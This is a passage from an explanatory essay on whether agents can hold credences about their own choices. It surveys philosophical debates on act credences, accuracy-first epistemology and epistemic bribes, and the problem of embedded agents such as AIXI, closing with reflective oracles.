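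Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an agent's credence that it will do A. Someone names a price for a ticket that pays 10 if the agent does A. The agent must decide whether to trade at that price before learning whether it will be the buyer or the seller. Suppose its credence in A is 0.7. At a price of 6, buying has an expected value of 1 and selling has an expected value of −1. If the agent judges the deal by its worst case, it refuses. It accepts only at a price of 7, where both expected values are 0. The deal gives it no extra reason to do A, because it might end up on either side. But any hint about which side it will be on would spoil the measurement, and the worst-case rule is controversial.

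The argument still holds for anyone who defines credences by bets. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) examine the theory of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 treated a degree of belief as a disposition to choose certain gambles. In that theory, a gamble on whether one will do A just adds a prize to doing A, so it can't measure belief. The argument doesn't apply to an embedded agent that stores its credences as numbers instead of deriving them from its betting behaviour.

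### Whether the agent would still have a choice

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent with act credences would have no real choice. Suppose again that B is worth 11 and A is worth 10, and that a ticket pays 10 if the agent does B. At any price below 10, buying the ticket and doing B is better than doing B without it. The agent should therefore pay up to 10 for the ticket, so its betting rate is 1. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will do B.

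Levi also holds the weak version of the thesis, on which an act that the agent is certain it won't perform isn't an option. A is therefore no longer an option, which leaves only the best act. Rules of rational choice would then have no options to exclude. Levi thinks such rules should sometimes forbid acts the agent could perform, so he rejects act credences.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent willing to buy a ticket and do B may be unwilling to buy the ticket alone. A motorist behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she might not change lanes. Levi replies that his agent controls both the purchase and the act, so it has no such doubt about doing B. If it did, it would be predicting its act and no longer deliberating about it.

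But even with full control, these betting rates can't both be credences. The agent would pay almost 10 for the ticket on B or, if offered the ticket on A instead, almost 9. The two rates, 1 and 0.9, add up to 1.9, but the agent can do only one of the acts, so its credences in them can't add up to more than 1.

Hájek also questions the other steps. A rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally, because its evidence about its own rationality is seldom conclusive. Even if it is certain, it may not yet have worked out which act is rational, and it can deliberate to find out. He also thinks people can be certain they won't do something they are still able to do. A diner may be certain that she won't order a shot of petrol, even if the restaurant offers one.

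This last disagreement matters in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent is certain that it will take the $5. Levi holds that taking the $10 is then no longer an option, so the agent has nothing to compare. Hájek holds that the agent can still take the $10 and needs a way to evaluate doing so. He would let it have conditional credences that aren't defined as ratios of probabilities, which avoids the undefined 0/0. Those credences would still need to be sensible, because his proposal allows the agent to believe that the $10 bill is a fake. The usual remedy of keeping every act's probability above zero satisfies the weak version of the thesis but not the strong one.

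### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn's second argument is simpler. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however likely it thought that act was, so its act credences play no role in the choice. Levi similarly calls act credences a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't think they are incoherent.

Rabinowicz answers that a belief's being useless isn't a reason to give it up. If a person had good evidence last week for a prediction about what she would choose today, starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. He also thinks such credences can be useful. For example, a person may sensibly spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take.

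Hájek adds that giving up act credences causes other problems. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Without a credence about his choice, he can't have one about whether she will worry. His credences about the trip would also disappear when he began to deliberate and return when he finished, but conditionalization lets credences change only in response to evidence. He points out that game theory also uses act credences. In the usual account of correlated equilibrium, for example, the players know the probabilities of everyone's actions, including their own.

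In the Death in Damascus case, a man following causal decision theory can't calculate the value of going to either city without a credence that he will go to Aleppo, so credences about one's own choice have a use within decision theory itself. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn responds by distinguishing the task of explaining how people deliberate from that of saying which choice is rational, and holds that decision theory isn't suited to explaining deliberation.

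Levi accepts that his thesis conflicts with causal decision theory, and he counts this against causal decision theory. In his view, Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem, because setting it up requires credences that would fix the agent's act credences. He would keep only theories that use the probabilities of outcomes given each act. Under such a theory, the agent should cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A causal decision theorist can reply that defecting is better whatever the twin does, so the agent doesn't need a credence about the twin. They can't give that reply in Death in Damascus, because which city is better depends on where Death is.

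The twins also show how easily act credences can return. Rabinowicz points out that conditional credences running in both directions can determine the unconditional ones. Suppose an agent thinks that, given either twin's move, the other is 90% likely to make the same move. Let a be its credence that it will cooperate, and t its credence that its twin will. Then

t = 0.1 + 0.8a

a = 0.1 + 0.8t

The only solution is 1/2 for both. To avoid having a credence about its own act, the agent must give up one set of conditional credences. It can give up those about its own move given its twin's, because it doesn't use them to choose.

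A learning agent has another use for act credences. The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues gives weights to possible universes, and these determine how likely it thinks each act is. Without act credences, it would have only the weights conditional on cooperating and those conditional on defecting. While deciding, it would have no opinion about which universe it was in, unless that was independent of its choice. Spohn may be right that the agent doesn't use its act credences when it chooses, but it can't drop them without also losing much of what it has learned about the world.

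### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher James Joyce gives act credences a larger role, treating an agent's prediction of its act as part of choosing it. In work from 2002 that Liu and Price discuss, he argues that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are usually self-fulfilling. As an act looks better to the agent, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on that act, and when it becomes certain, it has made its decision.

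Joyce thinks such an agent can ignore its earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. Suppose someone has refused dessert on 90% of previous evenings. If she now decides to order one, she can be confident that she will, because her new belief brings about the evidence that supports it. In terms of response functions, certainty that she will order dessert and certainty that she won't are both fixed points, and which one she reaches depends on what she wants. The same freedom would let an agent in the five-and-ten problem disregard a prediction that it will take the $5, but would not correct a false belief about the $10 bill.

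One worry about act credences is that they would let people reason "I will probably do this, so I should". Joyce agrees that such reasoning is always fallacious, but argues that his theory doesn't allow it, since an act's probability isn't used to calculate its value.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a case where a prediction seems to be a legitimate reason to act. A rebellious man enjoys defying predictions. If someone predicts with a probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. A machine predicts him with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but it can't be right once he sees them. The same thing can happen if he predicts himself. His response function is then the one Alice faces when her boss promotes her only if her credence is below 1/2, and it has no fixed point.

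The rebel enjoys defying his own predictions, so he can take them into account without making a mistake in reasoning. But he then has to either predict himself badly or act against his preferences. The essay concludes only that prediction sometimes fails, not that deliberating agents never have act credences. For an embedded agent, it matters whether its self-prediction influences its choice. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues doesn't use its self-prediction to choose, so its decision rule can't make it behave like the rebel. An agent that did use its self-prediction would need a fixed point, and might not have one.

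### The question an agent asks itself

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce describes a growing belief that one will do A, which Ramsey would call a developing intention to do A. Both sides accept that people settle what they will do by deciding rather than by collecting evidence about themselves.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) explain this through the philosopher Richard Moran's account of transparency. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, she considers whether it is raining rather than studying her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what she is going to do, she considers what to do. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks her whether she will have toast today and whether she expects to order it. While she is still deciding, the second question repeats the first.

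Hájek objects that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, including slight inclinations that nobody else can detect, so it would be odd if only onlookers could have credences about those choices. Liu and Price reply that a deliberating agent does have a special way of knowing what she will do, which is to decide. But while she is deciding, she has set aside the ordinary evidence that an onlooker would use.

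They also think that temporary gaps in credence are harmless. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, then learned something new and is still thinking it through. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, and she doesn't have a new one yet. Deliberation may produce the same kind of gap. But if Marple had to decide now whether to drink tea that the butler had brought her, she would need at least a provisional estimate of his guilt. Similarly, an agent that has to prepare for the results of its own choice before it has finished choosing needs a provisional estimate of what it will choose.

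Liu and Price agree that some systems can predict their acts while they deliberate. A person might carry a phone that estimates from her history how likely she is to order toast. They say that whether this estimate counts as her credence depends on what one means by an agent, and that in their preferred sense it doesn't count, because the phone isn't responsible for her decision. An embedded agent might likewise have a separate component that predicts its acts. Whether people call the component's output a credence makes no difference to how the agent behaves. But the output may change the agent's choice if the agent sees it before choosing, which can't happen if the agent uses it only afterwards to learn from what it did.

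### Resolutions that are hard to keep

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova argues that Hájek overlooks the best version of the thesis because he concentrates on easy choices, such as which wine to drink. Her main example, which comes from Berislav Marušić, is a person deciding whether to run a marathon who has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If this person believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. But if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

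Vavova compares a runner whose poor record gives her a 30% chance of keeping up her training with one who would certainly keep training but has a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to treat her training like a lottery, because she decides whether to continue. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without eliminating it. The first runner should still use her record as evidence that training will be difficult, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should arrange some support.

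Vavova suggests two ways to represent the difference. The runner might have a higher credence in success than the 30% her record supports, or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Vavova leaves the details of both open and admits that the first conflicts with the principle that credences should match known chances.

The fact that the training is up to her isn't enough to justify a higher credence. Suppose that confidence helps, and that her response function gives her a chance of 0.15 + 0.5x of keeping up the training, where x is her credence that she will. At a credence of 0.3, her chance is 0.3, which matches her record. If she could raise her credence to 0.9, her chance would double to 0.6, but she would be overconfident. Her record shows what happens when she expects to fail, so it doesn't determine what would happen if she were more confident. But under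 this response function, 0.3 is the only credence that equals the chance it produces. To justify a higher credence, she would have to change something else, for instance by finding a training partner.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also takes a middle position. It examines several arguments against using self-predictions in deliberation and finds that none justifies a complete ban. But it holds that what a person ought to do if she were fully rational and strong-willed still has some weight, even when she isn't. On this view, the runner can consider her likely failure when deciding whether to enter the race, but predicting that she will give up doesn't remove every reason to keep training.

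## Whether beliefs should be judged by the accuracy they cause

The runner's credence of 0.3 equals the chance of success it produces, but a lower credence would make her more accurate in expectation. Her expected squared error at credence x is 0.15 + 0.2x, which is 0.21 at 0.3. If she became certain of failure, her chance of success and her expected error would both drop to 0.15. She would be wrong to rule out success, but she would usually fail, and her error would then be zero.

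This looks like a reason to despair if accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, as accuracy-first epistemology holds. The programme's best-known argument is for probabilism. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) describes a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. One credence is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so his squared errors add up to 0.52. If he moved both to 0.5, the total would be 0.5 whether or not it rained. James Joyce proved in 1998 that, on a range of accuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible world. But the comparison assumes that the forecaster's credences don't affect whether it rains.

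Epistemic decision theory extends this approach to beliefs that have effects. It treats adopting a credence as an act and accuracy as the act's utility. People can't usually choose their credences, but Carr points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that the theory can be used to evaluate believers without giving them instructions.

### An epistemic bribe

Of Greaves's cases, Imps is the hardest for the theory. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out. So if she is certain that the child is there, each has a chance of 1/2. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out.

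If Emily believes that the first child is there, as she can see, her best credence for each of the other ten children is 1/2. Each of those credences has a squared error of 1/4, for a total of 2.5. If she denies that the first child is there, her error for that child is 1, but she can be certain and right about the other ten, so her total is 1.

With n children in the summerhouse, and a credence for each that equals the child's chance of coming out, her expected total is

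(1 − x)² + n × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n/4 − 1) × x(2 − x)

Since x(2 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x does, the bribe makes Emily more accurate overall only if n/4 is greater than 1, meaning there are more than four children in the summerhouse. With ten, the total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², so any doubt about the child she sees improves her overall accuracy. With four, the total is 1 whatever she believes, and with fewer than four she is most accurate if she is certain that the child is there. That threshold is specific to squared error, but Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone could design a bribe that improves overall accuracy.

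Greaves was torn about the case, although most philosophers who discuss it think Emily should believe what she sees. Selim Berker's *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* draws a parallel with ethics, where theories that derive what is right from what is good often permit implausible trade-offs.

### Four versions of the theory

The fault might lie in a particular decision rule, so Greaves compared several. One of her test cases, Embezzlement, is a version of Newcomb's problem for beliefs. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague predicts Charlie's beliefs very reliably, and could have scrambled some files before Charlie read them. If the colleague predicted that Charlie would have credence x in his guilt, he scrambled them with probability x. Everything in an unscrambled file is true, while each statement in a scrambled file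 is as likely to be false as true.

Suppose the files contain ten statements and the prediction is perfect. The expected error is 2.5 given that Charlie believes the colleague is guilty and 1 given that Charlie denies it, just as for Emily. But the colleague has already either scrambled the files or left them alone, so denying his guilt would be evidence that the files are sound but wouldn't cause them to be.

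A Savage-style rule evaluates every possible credence using the agent's current probabilities. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, this rule always favours the credences she already has. The evidential rule uses probabilities conditional on her adopting the new credence, and the causal rule uses the probabilities that would hold if she adopted it. The deliberational rule adds Arntzenius's requirement of equilibrium to the causal rule. In Greaves's cases, the rules favour the following credences.

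| Case | Savage-style | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Current credence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | Current credence | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | Current credence | 1/2 | Current credence | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | 1 in guilt, current credence in each statement | 0 in guilt, 1 in each statement | 1 in guilt, current credence in each statement | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each statement |
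| Imps | 1 in the visible child, current credence in the others | 0 in the visible child, 1 in the others | 0 in the visible child, 1 in the others | 0 in the visible child, 1 in the others |

Arrogance shows why the causal rule needs the extra requirement. Dave's belief doesn't affect his character, so the causal rule alone lets him keep whatever credence he has. But once he treats that credence as evidence, 1/2 is the only credence he can keep. In Embezzlement, the deliberational rule likewise lets Charlie take into account that someone certain of the colleague's guilt has probably been reading scrambled files.

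In Imps, the intuitive answer is a credence of 1 in the visible child and 1/2 in each of the others, but none of the rules gives this answer. The Savage-style rule gets the visible child right but leaves Emily's other credences wherever they started, and it fails in Promotion for the same reason. The causal rule avoided sacrificing accuracy about one thing for accuracy about others in Charlie's case, but it can't avoid this in Imps, because Emily's belief does cause the children to come out. Greaves concluded that judging beliefs by their consequences doesn't fit the intuitive notion of rational belief.

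### Conflicts with the Bayesian norms

In Leap, where Bob's chance of crossing the chasm equals his credence x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.3, and zero only at 0 and 1. If only accuracy matters, he should be certain of success or certain of failure, and both are equally good.

Each credence Bob could adopt equals the chance it produces. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, he has no reason to change his credence if he holds that chance fixed, so every credence is stable. But if he counts the effect that changing his credence would have on the chance, he has a reason to move it to 0 or 1.

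Carr uses a similar case to show that pursuing accuracy can conflict with conditionalization. A yoga student learns from her teacher that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do one. Before she learned this, her credence in success, conditional on her chance working this way, was 0.5, so conditionalization requires her credence to be 0.5 now. Both the evidential and the causal rule forbid that credence and require her to be certain that she will succeed or certain that she will fail.

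Carr thinks the student's evidence permits 0.5. The teacher's statement gives her no more reason to expect success than failure. It would also be odd for the same evidence to support complete confidence that she will do the handstand and complete confidence that she won't, but nothing in between. Greaves was more sympathetic to the extreme credences, since only they guarantee a perfect match with the truth.

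Michael Caie argued that pursuing accuracy can also conflict with probabilism. His examples use propositions about the agent's own credences, such as a sentence H that is true exactly when the agent's credence in H is at most 1/2. A coherent agent with credence x in H has credence 1 − x in its negation. If x is at most 1/2, H is true and the two squared errors add up to 2(1 − x)². If x is higher, H is false and they add up to 2x². A coherent agent therefore minimizes its total squared error by having credence 1/2 in both, which gives a total of 0.5.

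An incoherent agent can do better. A credence of 1/2 in H makes H true, so a credence of 0 in its negation adds no error, and the total error is 0.25. Caie concluded that such credences can be rational, although they add up to 1/2. An agent that used them to price bets would sell a $100 ticket on H for $50 and a $100 ticket on its negation for nothing, and would be sure to lose $50.

Joyce's theorem still holds here, but it no longer gives the agent a reason to switch to the credences it favors. Credences of 3/4 in H and 1/4 in its negation are closer to the truth than 1/2 and 0, whether H is true or false. If H is true, their total error is 0.125 instead of 0.25. But an agent that moved to 3/4 would make H false and end up with a total error of 1.125. The theorem compares the two sets of credences in the same world, but changing the credence in H from 1/2 to 3/4 also changes whether H is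 true.

### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein reply that these arguments confuse the act of adopting a credence with the state of having it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter when he buys margarine, the mistake is in her record. Acts are good when they change the world to fit what people want, whereas beliefs are good when they fit the world.

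Let I(b, w) be the inaccuracy of credences b in world w. Konek and Levinstein evaluate the act of adopting b by what it would cause, as in causal decision theory:

Σ c(w ‖ adopting b) × I(b, w)

They evaluate the state of having b using the agent's unconditional credences:

Σ c(w) × I(b, w)

In both formulas, lower values are better. An agent is epistemically irrational if she prefers, or given her evidence ought to prefer, some other state to her own. If she knows that her credences differ from the chances, as Emily does if she takes the bribe, she must use the chances to compare the states.

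Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. All eleven children are now certain to be outside, so full confidence that they are all there would be perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein judge her irrational because she ought to prefer those beliefs to her own. If she adopted them, each summerhouse child would come out with a chance of only 1/2, and her expected error would be 5. They don't count this against their verdict, because it is an effect of changing her beliefs. If she is instead certain of the child she sees and gives each of the others a probability of 1/2, no other beliefs fit the chances better, so she is rational.

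They accept that taking the bribe could still be the best act for someone who wants only accuracy. But the same could be true of building the Large Hadron Collider, and nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build one. They see taking the bribe as a practical choice, like choosing to believe that a partner is faithful despite evidence of an affair.

In Leap, their test permits any credence, but in Promotion it permits only 1/2. In the threshold case, where Alice gets the promotion if and only if her credence is below 1/2, the test permits no credence because there is no fixed point.

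Konek and Levinstein conclude that Alice is irrational whatever she believes, and argue that practical rationality has dilemmas of the same kind. For example, Betsy must press one of two buttons, which can detect her preferences. Whichever button she prefers pays $50, and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, button A pays $10 and button B pays nothing. Every preference she could have, including none, is therefore a mistake. They attribute this to the way the world is rather than to a flaw in their theory.

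Under the act-based test, Alice's best credence is exactly 1/2, at which she won't be promoted and her squared error is at its minimum of 0.25. But she would know that she wasn't going to be promoted, so she could see that this credence was wrong. Under the state-based test, all her options fail and can't be ranked.

### Whether rational belief still aims at accuracy

Konek and Levinstein think epistemic norms are a means to accuracy only by fitting beliefs to the world. On this view, how a belief affects its own accuracy doesn't count, which may seem strange if accuracy is what makes beliefs good. They defend the view with an analogy. Someone could guarantee that his partner wants her birthday present by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her desires better than if he had tried to work out what she wants, but he would have wrongly changed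 her desires to fit the present.

In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen objects that what makes a belief valuable doesn't imply that we should disregard accuracy that comes from changing the world. In Marxen's example, a trader is choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value, but the new car will lose value as soon as he buys it. A car's market value doesn't consist in what its purchase causes, but the trader should still take that effect into account. Konek and Levinstein therefore need a separate reason to disregard the accuracy a belief causes. The socks example makes their position attractive, but someone who cared only about the match would not object to the pill.

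The yoga student knows that if she were certain of success, she would be perfectly accurate. But if her current credence in success is 0.5, the formula for states gives certainty an expected squared error of 0.5. Half of the weight is on worlds where she fails, and she isn't certain of success in any of them. Carr argues that the formula therefore can't measure the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs. It measures how far a set of numbers is from the truth, including in worlds where nobody has those numbers as credences.

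Carr still prefers such formulas to the consequentialist ones because they preserve probabilism and conditionalization. But she thinks this choice raises a problem, since accuracy-first epistemology was supposed to explain why people should obey those norms. If rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy, the formulas need their own justification, and she doesn't think anyone has supplied one.

Carr also rejects Joyce's attempt to keep the aim of accuracy by separating acts from states. Joyce compares Caie's agent with someone offered a pill that will make them take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can recommend taking the pill and still call the later choice irrational. Carr replies that this doesn't work for the yoga student. If the student becomes certain of success, her credences are coherent and true. The only thing left to criticise is the change of belief,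 which violated conditionalization, and Joyce can't criticise that change while also recommending it.

### Refusing the bribe on grounds of accuracy

Joyce and Weatherson accept that beliefs should be as accurate as possible but deny that taking the bribe makes Emily more accurate. They object that Greaves counts only eleven propositions, although Emily's credences in those commit her to credences in many others. One is that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not outside. If Emily believes that the child she sees is there, this proposition has a chance of 0.5, which matches her credence. If she takes the bribe, her credence in it is 0 even though its chance is 1.

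Eleven children, each outside or not, give 2,048 complete possibilities. Joyce and Weatherson measure accuracy over every proposition that can be defined as a set of these possibilities. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain of a false possibility, in which the visible child is absent and the other ten are outside. She is then completely right about half of the propositions and completely wrong about the rest, so her average squared error is 0.5, the worst a coherent agent can have. If she believes her eyes, her average squared error is just under 0.25.

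This rules out only the full bribe. Suppose Emily lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.4, which gives each of the other children a chance of 0.8, and sets her other credences to match. Her expected average error across all propositions then falls from about 0.2498 to about 0.2485. She therefore becomes slightly more accurate by doubting what she can plainly see. Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that their theorem covers only moves to certainty in a specific falsehood, and they suspect that other bribes will often improve accuracy.

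Joyce's other proposal starts from the idea that credences are meant to be used, for example to make estimates and price bets. As Marxen reports it, a more accurate state can make another state irrational only if the more accurate one is ratifiable, meaning that no alternative would be more accurate supposing the agent had adopted it. The bribed state fails this test, because once Emily was in it, certainty about all eleven children would be more accurate. The bribed state therefore can't make it irrational for her to believe what she sees.

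Richard Pettigrew, another accuracy-first epistemologist, thinks it is rational to accept the bribe and offers an explanation for why it seems wrong. He argues that people judge beliefs by whether they fit the evidence, which is easier than calculating expected accuracy and almost always gives the same answer. In his view, this rule of thumb fails only in bizarre cases like Imps.

Marxen replies that beliefs often affect their own truth in ordinary life. In one of his cases, a basketball player, Markelle, is about to take an open shot and knows she has about a 30% chance of making it. Optimism would barely help, but certainty that she would miss would change her technique and make her miss. A credence of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while certainty of missing has an expected squared error of zero. The act-based rule therefore tells her to be certain that she will miss. Joyce's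 test doesn't rule this out, because that certainty is ratifiable.

Konek and Levinstein's test doesn't settle her case either, because credences of 0.3 and 0 in making the shot would both match the chances they produce. Conditionalization gives the expected answer, because she starts with a credence of 0.3 and has learned nothing that would lower it to 0.

Even when only one credence is stable, it may be unclear whether the evidence supports it. In another of Carr's examples, a person learns that the chance of an event will differ from her credence by 0.5, unless her credence is 0.79, in which case the chance will also be 0.79. Carr denies that this evidence supports the event to degree 0.79, and uses the case to argue against judging a belief by its distance from the chance. A defender of the equilibrium view can reply that even if the person knows only how the event's chance depends on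 her credence, that is enough to rule out every credence except 0.79, because any other would differ from the chance by 0.5.

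## Whether an agent can hold a true model of a world that contains it

In Carr's cases, the person already knows how the chance of an event depends on her credence. An agent that has to learn this from experience needs a prior that gives positive probability to the process that produces its observations, a condition called a grain of truth.

A Bayesian agent with a grain of truth is certain to predict accurately eventually. Suppose its prior gives the true process a weight of 1/1000. Its probability for any sequence of observations is then at least 1/1000 of the true probability. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log₂ p when an event with forecast probability p happens, so the penalty for a fair coin toss is 1 bit. The agent's total penalty can exceed that of someone who knows the true process by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, however long it observes. Errors of a fixed size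 would eventually add up to more than that, so they have to stop. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this holds even if the future is unlike the past.

The guarantee covers the agent's predictions of what it will observe, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns which hypothesis is true. In repeated Leap, the agent's credence in the true hypothesis stayed at 0.1 forever, although every prediction matched the true chance.

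When predictions affect outcomes, a true hypothesis has to refer to the agent's predictions, which in turn depend on that hypothesis. In repeated Promotion, suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to "chance 0.8", 0.3 to "chance 0.2" and 0.1 to "the chance is one minus my prediction". Its prediction x must then satisfy

x = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − x)

which gives x ≈ 0.58. An agent with three hypotheses can solve this equation. It is much harder for an agent that considers every possible program.

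### Why AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. Any agent that learns every computable environment has the same problem. Suppose a program could compute such an agent's predictions. A second program, like Dawid's opponent, could then run the first and always produce the observation that the agent thinks less likely. The second program would be a computable environment that the agent never learns to predict, so the agent can't be computable.

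Stronger hypotheses don't by themselves close the gap between a predictor and the hypotheses it can consider. Some programs run forever without producing another output, and a predictor that waits for one of them will get stuck. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explained in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that Solomonoff's method of prediction therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. But a halting oracle only handles ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses one is no longer an ordinary program. If the hypotheses can also use the halting oracle, the predictor needs a stronger oracle. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same gap reappears with any deterministic oracle.

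### Players who learn about each other

Game theorists met this problem when they studied players who try to predict one another. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a known game forever and see every move. They proved that if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and acts on its beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is finding a set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

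A small set of strategies can contain a best reply to any belief about which of them the other player is using. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Once anyone has defected, the best reply is to defect forever. Before that, a player only has to choose when to defect first, so the best reply is always another strategy of the same kind. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may lie outside the set.

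Other results suggested that no large set could work. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses predictably will lose to anyone who learns the pattern. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in games like this, no set of strategies can meet four reasonable requirements at once. The players should be able to learn to predict each other, and the set should contain a nearly best reply. For each strategy in the set, the set should also contain simple variations, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped. For each randomised strategy, it should contain a deterministic one whose actions the randomised strategy always takes with at least some minimum probability.

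In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied rational players whose payoffs vary by small random amounts. A rational player randomises between two actions only if they are exactly equally good. The random variation gives an exact tie probability zero, so the players don't randomise. They therefore either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to exploit what they predict.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

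An obvious way to include AIXI in its own model is to have it predict its actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call Joint AIXI. It treats its alternating actions and percepts as one sequence, and predicts that sequence with a mixture over all programs that gives simpler programs more prior weight. Like other evidential agents, it gives more weight to programs that predicted its actions well.

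In a very simple test world, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept repeats its choice. AIXI gives this echo world some fixed positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the true percepts, given its actions, never falls below that weight. For Joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. On that sequence, Joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, fifty such predictions would multiply the probability of the true percepts by at most about 0.005.

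The missing probability goes mainly to the possibility that no further percept will arrive. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a normalised version, which scales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If Joint AIXI gave the correct percept 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, normalising would raise the correct one to about 0.998. They prove that the normalised version learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that it also learns environments with random percepts, but the question is open.

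The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual theorems give no useful guarantee for them. The agent might never choose a sequence that makes it fail. No program can produce such a sequence. An agent that chose 1 every time, for example, would have a computable history and would learn to predict it. The theorem shows that Joint AIXI lacks AIXI's guarantee, but it is unknown how well Joint AIXI would predict the actions it chose itself.

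### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which allow a predictor to be among its own hypotheses. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins. Given a program, an input and a threshold p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The programs can use the same oracle, so a program can query it about itself.

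Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent possibility is that the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

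The table gives the consistent answers for this program and two others.

| Program | Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if the answer is no, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outputs 1 if the answer is no, threshold 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Outputs 1 if the answer is yes, threshold 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

The program with threshold 0.8 resembles the brain-scanner claim, but here the event does have a probability of 0.8, because the oracle's random answer determines whether it happens.

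This solution assumes that Alice's boss can learn about her credence only through a reflective oracle. She can then hold a credence of 1/2 and have a 1/2 chance of promotion. If the boss could compare her exact credence with 1/2, she would still have no fixed point. Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction because no program that uses one can test whether a probability exactly equals a threshold.

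A fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists. Any list that gives the chance of a yes for every question determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a list whose answers are correct for the behaviour it produces. The correct answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability crosses the threshold, so Brouwer's theorem, which requires continuity, doesn't apply directly. But at the threshold any chance of a yes from 0 to 1 is acceptable, which fills the gap, and a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem covers rules that allow a range of values in this way.

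That proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that for each question, a program can produce guesses that converge to the correct answer, but nobody can tell in general how close the latest guess is.

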